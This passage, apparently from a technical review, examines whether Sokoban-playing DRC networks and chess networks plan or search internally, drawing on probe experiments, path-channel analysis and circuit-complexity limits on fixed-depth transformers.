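The data-efficiency test compared the two DRCs when trained on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. After training on 10,000 levels, the large DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the small one did 33.5 points worse. The large network also generalised better when both learned by imitating an expert's moves. Its advantage may therefore come from an architecture that suits the game, whether or not the network plans.

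The third test measures the return on extra thinking steps. Guez and colleagues took five trained DRCs and made each one wait for up to ten steps at the start of 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. Success rose by about 5%. A standard LSTM, whose memory does not follow the layout of the board, did not improve, so recurrence alone is evidently not enough to make waiting useful.

The choice of levels probably made a gain easier to find. Guez and colleagues built the medium set by generating new levels and keeping those that the small DRC with its memory erased failed to solve in all ten attempts. The set therefore favours networks that can carry a computation from one step to the next. On the ordinary levels, a network that already solves 99% has almost no room to improve.

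External search could still solve considerably more of the hardest levels. A DRC with nine layers, each applied once per step, solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. Levin Tree Search, a search program guided by a small DRC, solved 94% but took 10 hours.

### Which levels does waiting help?

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC for about 2 billion steps, following the original method closely, and studied the effect of extra thinking steps in more detail. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels from 76.6% to about 81.3%. The rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Harder levels gained more than easier ones.

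In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in a DRC they had trained separately. It solved more medium and hard levels when they gave it up to five thinking steps.

The average hides losses as well as gains. The table shows what happened to the medium levels when Taufeeque and colleagues added six thinking steps:

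| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.50% |

With extra thinking steps, the network solved about 30% of the levels it had previously failed, but failed about 3% of those it had previously solved. If equal numbers of levels had changed in each direction, the average success rate would have stayed flat even though the extra steps changed the outcome of many levels.

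Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions. However, the number of steps the DRC needed was only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search program that Taufeeque and colleagues used to find the shortest solutions. This suggests that different levels are hard for the DRC and for A*, but it does not rule out some other form of search in the network.

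### Waiting prevents a premature push

In one medium level, the DRC fails if it has to move immediately. It first pushes box C one square to the right. When it then tries to bring box A to a target, it blocks the way for box B and can't solve the level. With six thinking steps, it takes A to its target first, which leaves room for B and then C.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that, across many solved levels, thinking steps made the network place the first three boxes later but the fourth sooner. Without these steps, the network tends to pursue immediate progress, which can make the last box harder to place. They conclude that thinking steps help by preventing such greedy early pushes.

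The timing of the extra computation therefore matters more than the total. A DRC that takes 40 steps to solve a level already runs through 360 layers, and six thinking steps add only 54. But those 54 come before the first push, when no move has yet ruled out a solution, and the same computation later could not free a box already stuck in a corner.

They also trained a probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. During the thinking steps, the plan the probe decoded from the network grew longer and matched the agent's later moves more closely. The probe could predict some moves about 50 steps ahead.

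Changing the activations along the probe's directions could also redirect the boxes. The network pushed a box in the new direction in 43.7% of attempts on average. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure was 77.8%. Part of the difference arises because changes were less likely to work when they would obviously have lost the level, such as by trapping a box against a wall.

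These findings make it hard to dismiss the gain as a warm-up effect, in which the DRC starts each level with an empty memory and a few idle steps merely let its activations settle into their usual range. Such an effect would explain a gain that levels off quickly, but it would not easily explain why the plan gets longer and more accurate, or why the network solved a few levels from outside the training set only after 32 or even 128 thinking steps.

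If extra thinking steps improve a network's play, that is stronger evidence that it plans than that it searches, because search requires comparing several plans. A network that slowly repairs a single plan, lengthening it where it is incomplete and correcting it where it runs into a wall, would also make fewer mistakes if it had time to finish before the first push. The return curve alone therefore can't show whether a network compares several plans or repairs one.

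### Walking in circles

The DRC also gains thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle before it pushes a box, returning to where it started with every box still in place. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. It happens mostly near the start of a level, when irreversible pushes are still to come.

Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The probe's accuracy rose by 1.40 percentage points per step while the network was circling, compared with 0.84 at the same stage of levels in which it was not. Both results fit the idea that circling gives the network time to improve its plan before it acts.

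A second probe, trained to detect whether the network was partway through a circle, did poorly. It had an F1 score of 31%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always answers "yes". F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects. The network therefore may not represent that it is pacing, even though training has made pacing common.

Pacing has a price. Every step costs 0.1 points in this version of the game, and training also discounts future rewards by 3% per step. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, provide a way to estimate when such a delay is worthwhile. They model an agent that can take "thought actions", which change its internal state but leave the world as it was. Reinforcement learning of the kind they analyse selects a thought action only if

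γ · *v*(*s*, τ′) > *q*(*s*, τ, *a*) for every ordinary action *a*.

Here *s* is the state of the world, τ is the agent's internal state before the thought, and τ′ is its internal state afterward. The left side is the value of acting from the new internal state, discounted by γ, and the right side is the value of acting now.

For a circle of six steps, the discount is 0.97⁶, or about 0.83, so the position must be worth at least 20% more to the agent after the circle than before to justify it. The step costs, which Hanna and Corrado's model leaves out, raise this requirement further. Circling can still be worthwhile when an immediate push would often lose the level, but a network that paced before every easy push would give up a good deal of reward.

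A DRC with no forced thinking steps may already spend several steps pacing in circles, which gives it extra time to think. Forced steps partly replace this pacing, so the measured gain of 4.7 points probably understates how much the network depends on time to think. A network that always paced for as long as it needed would have a flat return curve, because forced steps would only replace its pacing.

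### The gain declines late in training

Bush and colleagues found that the benefit from extra steps appeared at about the same time in training as plans that a probe could read from the network, which supports a connection between the two. But in Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC, the benefit on medium levels slowly declined later in training, while the network's success rate on those levels without extra steps rose from 47.9% after 100 million training steps to 70.4% after a billion and 76.6% after 2 billion.

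Such a decline is expected if the network learns to make better use of its first nine layers. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal agent in their model never takes a thought action, because it could take the better ordinary action immediately. In their example, an agent must walk along a ten-position corridor to a goal. Its initial policy is to walk the wrong way, but a thought action switches it to a policy of walking the right way. After one round of improvement, the agent thinks first and then walks to the goal. After four, it thinks only when it is far from the goal, and after ten, it walks to the goal without thinking.

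A DRC with about 1.3 million weights is unlikely to reach such an optimum in a game as hard as Sokoban, so waiting could still bring some benefit however long the network trained. The decline shows that the size of this benefit is a poor measure of how much a network plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes on the finished network, after the benefit had shrunk, and still found plans that predicted and influenced its moves.

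### Larger levels and zig-zag paths

The trained DRC accepts only 10 × 10 boards, because its last layers expect an input of that size. Its recurrent layers treat every square alike and can run on a board of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the last layers with a simple rule that reads the next move from the recurrent layers. The rule agreed with the original network's choice 83% of the time. They then tried the modified network on collections of levels made for human players, with 0 to 128 thinking steps. A selection of the results shows how much the return depended on the levels:

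| Collection | Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Best result | Thinking steps at best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Yoshio Automatic | 52 | 28.8% | 36.5% | 2 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Howard's 1st set | 100 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Sokoban | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

Each of the three gains is only four levels, and picking the best of several settings exaggerates them. Extra thinking steps never improved the result in the last three collections, one of which was easy for the network and two of which were almost or entirely too hard for it. The same weights therefore gave a rising curve for some collections and a flat one for others.

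In a more controlled test, Taufeeque and colleagues used levels in which the agent has to push boxes from left to right along a path that zig-zags up and down through a series of vertical lanes. They could make these levels any size by adding lanes. The network solved levels up to 15 × 15, with five lanes, but failed on all the larger ones, where it pushed boxes through some of the lanes without finding a complete path to the targets.

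Given enough time and memory, a textbook search program would extend its paths through a sixth lane in the same way as through the first five. If the DRC's failures persisted however many extra thinking steps it had, they would therefore be evidence against a fully general search procedure in the network.

Flat returns to extra thinking steps on larger levels may come from a limit on how long a plan the network can hold, so they do not show that it has stopped planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network builds plans by extending paths from square to square. Multiplying the weights responsible for these extensions by 1.4 helped the network keep long paths stable in its memory, and it solved a 40 × 40 level. The network learned its original weights on small boards, where a path never has to be very long. If its plan on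 a larger board fades as fast as it grows, more thinking steps would not help.

### A network that plans but cannot wait

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet with about 3.1 million weights, more than twice as many as the DRC. It has no memory between time steps, so if it waits and the board stays the same, its output stays the same too. Extra thinking steps therefore cannot improve its play.

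A probe using activations from all the ResNet's layers together could predict future box movements almost as well as a probe on the DRC, with an F1 score of 84.5% compared with 86.4%. It still predicted moves with about 80% accuracy 50 steps before they happened. Probes trained on one layer at a time improved over the first four layers and reached at most 63.9%, which suggests that the network builds up its plan from layer to layer.

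Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the accuracy of the probe that the ResNet shares the DRC's plan representation. For the DRC, they also showed that changing the plan changed the network's moves. They report no such experiment for the ResNet, so it is less certain that the ResNet uses the information the probe detects.

The ResNet was a weaker player at the end of training, with 59.4% of medium levels solved compared with the DRC's 76.6%. Part of this difference is simply that it learned more slowly. The next table pairs the two networks at points in training when they solved the same share of ordinary levels:

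| Network | Training steps | Ordinary levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| DRC | 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| ResNet | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% |
| DRC | 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |

In the first pair, the ResNet did slightly better on the medium levels, although Guez and colleagues had selected those levels because a network without memory failed them. In the second pair, the DRC was about 7 points ahead. Its ability to keep computing across time steps may explain that lead, but the ResNet, which cannot benefit from extra thinking steps, came close to matching the DRC, which does.

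## Is the Sokoban network's planning a search?

Extra thinking steps make the DRC's plan longer and more accurate, but this could happen whether the network compares several plans or repairs a single one. Researchers who have studied its internals have reached different conclusions. Bush and colleagues describe its planning as a parallel search that works from both ends of each route. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it does not search. In 2025, part of the same team traced how the network's weights build a route and found several components of a search algorithm. The three papers come from overlapping groups, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all of them.

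### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They guessed that a DRC would store its plan in pieces, one for each square of the board, and trained probes to read two of these pieces:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

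Each probe has five possible outputs, including "never". It takes as input only the 32 numbers that a layer's memory holds for one square, so it has 160 weights. A probe this small is unlikely to work out the future by itself, and similar probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse. Including the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square in that square's activations.

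Together, the answers for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over five thinking steps (15 runs through the network's layers), these routes became better predictions of what the network later did.

To see how the routes form, the team designed simple levels by hand. Some routes grew forward from a box and others grew backward from a target, and several could grow during the same run. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the player off from another box. A longer route soon replaced this one. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target.

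The team also changed some levels during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network formed a detour in all five published examples, but when removing a wall opened a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may represent some routes as complete and stop revising them. If so, further thinking steps would not improve those routes, even though the network had planned them.

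Another set of levels had a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the second box straight onto its target seals the corridor and loses the level. The network needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the published examples, the network's planned route extended backward from the far end, and the network changed its first push once the route reached the entrance.

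### Editing the route

To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited its activations in levels with a short and a long route. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. The network normally takes the short route.

The edit adds the probe's weights for answer *k*, *w*<sub>k</sub>, to the activations on a square, *g*, giving *g* + *w*<sub>k</sub>. The team added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of a similar size.

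| Layer edited | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely across sets of weights. But the probe weights did much better in almost every comparison, which is good evidence that the plan influences the network's moves.

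Taufeeque and colleagues object that these levels are too simple to need much long-term planning. In hard levels, their own edits to the player's direction worked in only 20.7% of cases, even when they counted success in any alternative direction. Edits to the boxes' directions were much more effective.

Probes of this kind are also limited to one answer per square, so if the network represents two competing directions for the same box, they show only the stronger one. A network comparing routes could therefore look as if it had only one plan at a time.

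### Channels that store future moves

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found a way to read the plan without probes. The DRC has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square. The team inspected all of them by hand and found 20 that represent future pushes of boxes, 10 that represent future moves of the player, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. A high value in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box on that square to the right.

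Some path channels cover pushes in roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover pushes 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square, for example when two boxes will cross it at different times.

To check the labels, the team erased the path channels' previous values and recomputed them from the previous observation alone, so that they could not store a plan over several time steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 non-path channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

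Directly editing the box channels changed the network's move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe in the revised version of the team's earlier study. For the player's own moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The team says the probes scored lower because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### One box, one wall and two routes

The network updates its path channels with kernels, small grids of weights that update each square using the values on that square and its neighbours. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. The following example shows how they can build one route and abandon another. The level has one box and a wall two squares high, and the example leaves out where the player has to stand to push.

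| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | box | empty | empty |
| **Centre** | empty | wall | empty |
| **Bottom** | empty | wall | target |

The box can reach the target by going right twice and then down twice. If it goes down twice first, the wall blocks its way to the right.

1. The network first activates squares near the box and the target. On the box's square, both the "right" and "down" channels become active. On the square above the target, "down" becomes active, because a push down from there would put a box on the target.
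2. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these routes by one square at a time. Forward kernels extend them from the box along the top row and down the left column. Backward kernels extend the target's route up to the top-right corner. Weaker kernels add turns, which connect the top row to the right column and start a push to the right from the bottom-left square.
3. That push leads into the wall, where the network produces a negative value. Backward kernels carry the negative value back along the route, to the bottom-left square, up the left column and finally to the box.
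4. On the box's square, "right" and "down" inhibit each other, so the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and that each loses half of the other's starting value. "Down" then has 0.35 and "right" has 0.20, so the blocked route is ahead. If the negative value from the wall takes 0.5 off the starting value of "down", then "down" has −0.15 and "right" has 0.45, so the open route is ahead. In this way, a route can win at first and lose later without any part of the network examining the whole board.

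Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of backtracking in a 20 × 20 level. A route growing back from the target reached a dead end and faded. Another branch then grew until it met the route from the box. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the blocked route survived, and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

They then repeated the test in 512 other levels, at points where part of a plan next to a square with a negative value lost more than half its activation in one step. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team expected a lower figure for the short-term channels because negative values there also serve other purposes, such as competition between directions.

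A level built to study the competition had two equally good routes. Both appeared almost at once, and within about two time steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. Removing the kernels that connect the two directions left both routes active. Four other DRCs, trained from different random starting weights, developed broadly the same channels and kernels.

### The case for calling it search

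The level with two equal routes shows that the network represents competing plans and selects among them, as the definition of search requires. The extension kernels also contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a push moves a box, and their negative values rule out impossible pushes.

Evaluation is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in the path channels to estimates of how good each move is, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network usually picks the move with the higher activation. But these activations do not measure the reward a route would bring, since longer routes earn less reward and their activations are no weaker.

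The network usually takes the shorter route because that route reaches the target first. The team showed this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two.

A race of this kind can still be a search. Breadth-first search extends every route at the same rate and returns the first to reach the goal. It doesn't need to score the routes, because the first to arrive is the shortest. The DRC's race works in much the same way when all routes start together, so the order of arrival can serve as a rough evaluation.

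Nor does the use of a local rule disqualify the network. Value Iteration Networks, which Guez and colleagues compared with the DRC, have a planning procedure of this type built in. One version they tried repeatedly updates the value of each action *a* on every square by

*Q*<sub>a</sub> = *R* + γ(*W*<sub>a</sub> ∗ *V*),

where *R* is a map of rewards, *V* a map of current values, γ the discount on future reward, and *W*<sub>a</sub> a kernel that collects values from nearby squares. After enough repetitions, a square's value can depend on a reward many moves away. The DRC seems to have learned a cruder relative of this procedure, in which activations spread along routes but do not shrink to reflect the cost of each step.

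### The case for a single plan under repair

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a comparison between complete plans and did not find one. They trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. Probes that used the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate, while those limited to one square explained between 41.0% and 79.2%. The team found no sign in the single-square readings of separate values attached to different plans. They think the whole-board probes were probably counting the squares the player would step on, a number that almost determines the reward because every step carries a penalty.

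They also cite the weak relationship between the number of thinking steps a level needs and the number of positions A* examines. But A* examines positions one at a time, while the DRC extends many routes at once, so the DRC's thinking time should depend mainly on how far a route has to grow, as it did in the corridor levels.

In one training level, the DRC pushed a box onto a target, removed it to make room for a second box, then removed the second to put the first back, and repeated this cycle indefinitely. A search over complete plans for both boxes should reject the cycle, because it never solves the level. Taufeeque and colleagues say such failures are rare. In a level they built with two equally good paths for the player, the network went right for three steps, then turned back and went left. It had evidently started to act before its choice of path was stable.

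### Two levels of planning

The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if we separate finding a route for a single box from solving the whole level. For a single box, the DRC generates alternative routes, prunes dead ends and lets the remaining routes compete. This fits Bush and colleagues' description, and it counts as search if reaching the target first is an acceptable way to evaluate a route. The 2024 study could easily have missed this competition because its main probe gave only one answer per square.

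Solving a whole level also requires matching each box to a target and choosing the order in which to move them. The evidence fits the repair of a single plan better than a comparison of several. Routes change when they conflict, but nobody has found the network representing two complete solutions at once, with a value for each. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its plan.

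Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless claim that the DRC proves some agents are mesa-optimisers. The claim depends on whether the path channels' bias toward routes that connect a box to a target counts as an objective represented inside the network.

A level with two boxes could distinguish between the two accounts of how the network solves whole levels. The first box would have two routes that reach its target at the same time, but one would later force the second box to take a long detour. If the network compares complete plans, both routes should stay active until the effect on the second box is clear, and each should have a value that reflects the total reward. Changing only that value should reverse the choice. If the network repairs a single plan, it should settle on one route early and change it only if a conflict reaches that route, and there should be no separate value to edit.

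## How much search fits into one pass of a network with fixed depth?

The DRC can lengthen a route by running its layers again, but Leela's policy network runs its 15 layers only once before it outputs a move, so any search it does must finish within those layers. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, gives some idea of how far such a search could go.

### Depth and width

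The depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the last. Its width is the amount of work it does at once in a single step. Suppose we have 64 switches and want to know whether an odd number of them are on. Going through them one at a time takes 63 steps, one for each switch after the first. We could also combine the switches in 32 pairs, then combine the results in 16 pairs, and so on, which takes six rounds because 2⁶ = 64. Both methods combine two results 63 times, but the paired method does up to 32 of these operations at once.

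Computer scientists describe such computations as circuits. A circuit takes in bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, define a circuit's size as its number of gates and its depth as the longest path from an input to the output.

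They also use threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) *k* of their inputs are 1. With these, the switch problem needs only three levels of gates. For every odd number *k*, one threshold gate checks whether at least *k* switches are on, and another checks whether at most *k* are. An AND gate checks that both are true, and an OR gate combines the answers for all the odd numbers. The circuit for a million switches is much wider than the one for 64, but no deeper.

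### The limit on fixed depth

TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. The depth is the same for inputs of any length, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube.

The class NC¹ limits gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so each doubling of the input adds a fixed number of levels. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives the switch problem as an example and solves it with a balanced tree of pairs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

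Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. They trace this limit to the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train. A layer updates every token at once, using weighted sums over the other tokens, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce that update. Stacking 15 layers makes the circuit about 15 times as deep as the circuit for one layer, but its depth still doesn't grow with the input's length.

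*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical network uses. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. If so, those limits would also apply to AlphaZero's network, which has a fixed number of layers but is not a transformer.

Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but this was still unproven in January 2026, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

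### Game trees as formulas

Imagine a game in which every line of play ends in a win or a loss for White. When it is White's turn, White wins if at least one move leads to a win, which is an OR. When it is Black's turn, White wins only if every reply leads to a win for White, which is an AND. If each player has one turn and a choice of two moves, White wins when

(*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND *d*)

equals 1, where *a* to *d* are the results of the four lines. If *b* is 0 and the others are 1, Black can refute White's first option but not the second.

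Conversely, any formula made of AND, OR and NOT can be turned into a game of this kind. De Morgan's rules move every NOT down to the inputs. Neighbouring gates of the same type merge, and where two levels of the same type would still meet, a single-input gate goes between them, which is a forced move in the game. *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (2026) uses the same steps to arrange circuits in alternating levels without making them deeper.

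Evaluating game trees is therefore at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. A circuit in this class has two-input gates and a depth of at most *c* log₂ *n* for some constant *c*. Copying every part that the circuit uses more than once turns it into a tree with at most

2<sup>*c* log₂ *n*</sup> = *n*<sup>*c*</sup>

leaves. This is a polynomial number, so the tree is not too large to use as an input. *PriSrv* (2026), a cryptography paper, calls the equivalence between formulas and NC¹ circuits well known.

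If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can correctly evaluate game trees of every size. Such a transformer would solve every problem in NC¹, which would imply that the two classes are equal.

A search is harder to fit into a network of fixed depth when it covers more plies. A three-ply tree needs three levels of gates whether each position has 3 legal moves or 300, because a single AND or OR gate in a threshold circuit can have any number of inputs. More legal moves make the tree wider but not deeper, so a network of fixed depth can evaluate all trees up to some number of plies if it is wide enough.

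The argument also assumes that the input lists the result of every line. A chess network receives only the position, so it would also have to generate the lines and judge their final positions within the same layers.

### Adding depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied transformers that repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs. They proved that repeating the block in proportion to the logarithm of the input length is enough to solve two problems that, under standard assumptions, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve for inputs of every length.

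One problem is recognising regular languages, which means tracking a system with a fixed number of states through a sequence of events. Suppose someone swaps five cups a thousand times and we want to know where each cup ends up. We can combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. The other is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of two-way links.

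They also worked out what a transformer with a fixed number of layers could handle:

| Layers | Longest sequence | Largest graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 | 440,000 symbols | 2.1 billion points |

The extra 48 layers let the network handle a graph whose size has doubled 24 times, so each doubling takes two layers. For sequences, each doubling takes about four.

At the same rate, a graph with 64 points, one for each square of a chessboard, would need about 30 layers, twice as many as Leela's network has. But that is the depth one general construction needs, and a network whose layers all have different weights might need fewer.

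In training experiments on hard regular languages, the depth that transformers needed closely matched the theory. Width is a poor substitute for depth on these problems, because it would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

Language models can also add depth by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token requires another pass and the model can read what it has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal's TC⁰ bound applies to an answer from a single pass, so it does not cover this case. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) summarises several results on what the written steps add. Feng and colleagues showed that the steps let a transformer of constant size solve dynamic programming problems that are otherwise beyond fixed depth. Li and colleagues showed that *T* written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit with *T* gates.

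For tracking states and finding connections, the number of written steps has to grow faster than log *n*, so adding layers is more efficient. Training can also move written steps into layers. Ma and Sojoudi describe work by Huang and colleagues in which a transformer first learns with intermediate steps, and training then removes them in stages. The network then computes the parity of *k* bits, the same calculation as in the switch problem, with only log₂ *k* layers and no written steps.

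The DRC's thinking steps add depth without producing text. Each one passes the network's whole internal state to the next, whereas a written step adds only one token to the text.

### Joining paths end to end

How far a network can search in one pass depends on how it uses its layers. If it starts at one point and extends a route by one step per layer, it needs 16 layers to cover 16 steps. If each layer instead joins known paths end to end, four layers are enough. The first layer joins single steps into paths of two steps, and the next three layers build paths of 4, 8 and 16 steps.

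Let *R*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the network has found a path from *x* to *y* after ℓ layers, and let every point count as connected to itself. The next layer computes

*R*<sub>ℓ+1</sub>(*x*, *z*) = OR over all *y* of [*R*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*, *y*) AND *R*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*y*, *z*)].

In words, there is a path from *x* to *z* if some midpoint *y* connects them. The reach after ℓ layers is 2<sup>ℓ</sup> steps.

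The extra reach requires more width. To extend a route from one starting point, the network only has to mark which points it has reached. To join paths, it needs paths from every point, because the second half of a path could begin anywhere. On a board with 64 squares, it has to track 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares instead of 64 single squares.

This is feasible when the points are squares, but not when they are whole positions. In the Sokoban levels from the earlier experiments, the area inside the outer wall has 64 squares. Four boxes and a player can occupy them in up to 38 million ways, which gives more than 10¹⁵ pairs of positions. The DRC's memory holds 9,600 numbers, too few even for one entry per position. This may be why researchers have found competing routes for single boxes in that memory, but no comparison of complete solutions.

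Planning is also harder with an opponent, because a chess plan has to work against every reply, while Sokoban requires only one route that works. Joining two promising lines in chess is not enough if the opponent can leave the first before it reaches the second.

The direction of the links also matters. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* that depth proportional to log *N* is enough to decide connectivity in graphs with two-way links, where *N* is the number of points and links combined. If a standard conjecture is true, a transformer of modest width needs at least this much depth. For one-way links and shortest paths, their construction also has logarithmic depth, but its width grows slightly faster than √*N*, so it would have to be more than ten times as wide for a graph 100 times larger. It is not known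 whether a narrower network would work.

Most moves in chess and Sokoban are closer to one-way links. A player can't take back a capture or pull a box out of a corner.

### Searching a graph with two layers or more

Ma and Sojoudi studied a transformer that receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and a target, and writes out a depth-first search one point at a time. The search moves to an unvisited neighbour, or back to the point it came from if there are none left. The written record keeps track of where the search has been, so each pass only has to choose the next move.

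A single layer can do this only if it is very wide. Each link appears in the input as one token for its source and another for its target. When the layer reads a target token, that token contains no information yet about the source it belongs to. The layer must therefore pass on enough information to recover the target of any link that might be needed. For a graph with *N* points and many links, Ma and Sojoudi proved that

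number of heads × width × bits of precision

must grow at least in proportion to *N*².

With two layers, this product only has to grow in proportion to *N* log *N*. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 for 1,000 points, instead of a million. The first layer copies each source onto the token of its target. The second has two attention heads, one for moving forward and one for going back.

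Suppose the forward head gives a score of 2 to every neighbour of the current node but cancels it for those already visited. The other head gives a score of 1 to the node the search came from. The search then moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise goes back.

More layers let the network look ahead before each move by joining paths. A network with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, can check whether the target lies within

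*L* = 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup>

steps:

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 17 |

Three of the layers prepare the links, collect each point's immediate neighbours and choose the move. Each remaining layer doubles the distance covered. By this formula, a network with 15 layers could look 4,097 steps ahead.

We know from its construction that such a network searches within a single pass. It represents paths through several neighbours, checks whether each path can reach the target in time, and chooses a neighbour whose path can. Rerunning it still doesn't improve the result.

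The check only shows that the target is close enough, so the network may not take the shortest path. A longer look-ahead also doesn't guarantee that the whole search will finish much sooner.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the two-layer network. They fixed the first layer and trained only the weights that determine where the second layer's heads attend. Each training example contained the same small graph, with its points relabelled, and part of a correct search. With suitable initial weights, the network learns to search every graph with the same number of points, including graphs with loops and dead ends.

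If all the trainable weights start equal, the backtracking head may never begin to work, depending on how the training algorithm handles an abrupt change in the slope of the loss.

An experiment with 16 points tested the network on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. The network learned the right move early in most of them. It took about 500 times as long to learn the right move in some situations where the current point had a link directly back to the previous point, because both heads then favoured going back.

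The proof about training does not cover the deeper networks that join paths, but Ma and Sojoudi note that Saparov and colleagues found a similar growth in reach in small trained transformers.

### How much of a chess tree could Leela's network hold?

If every position has 30 legal moves, a full tree has 30³ = 27,000 leaves after three plies and 30⁴ = 810,000 after four. Each layer of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied passes on 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers. At one number per leaf, a three-ply tree would take up a little over half of a layer's numbers, but a four-ply tree would need more than 16 times as many as a layer has. Even if the network divided the four-ply tree evenly among all 15 layers, each layer would have to hold 54,000 leaves, which is still more than 49,152.

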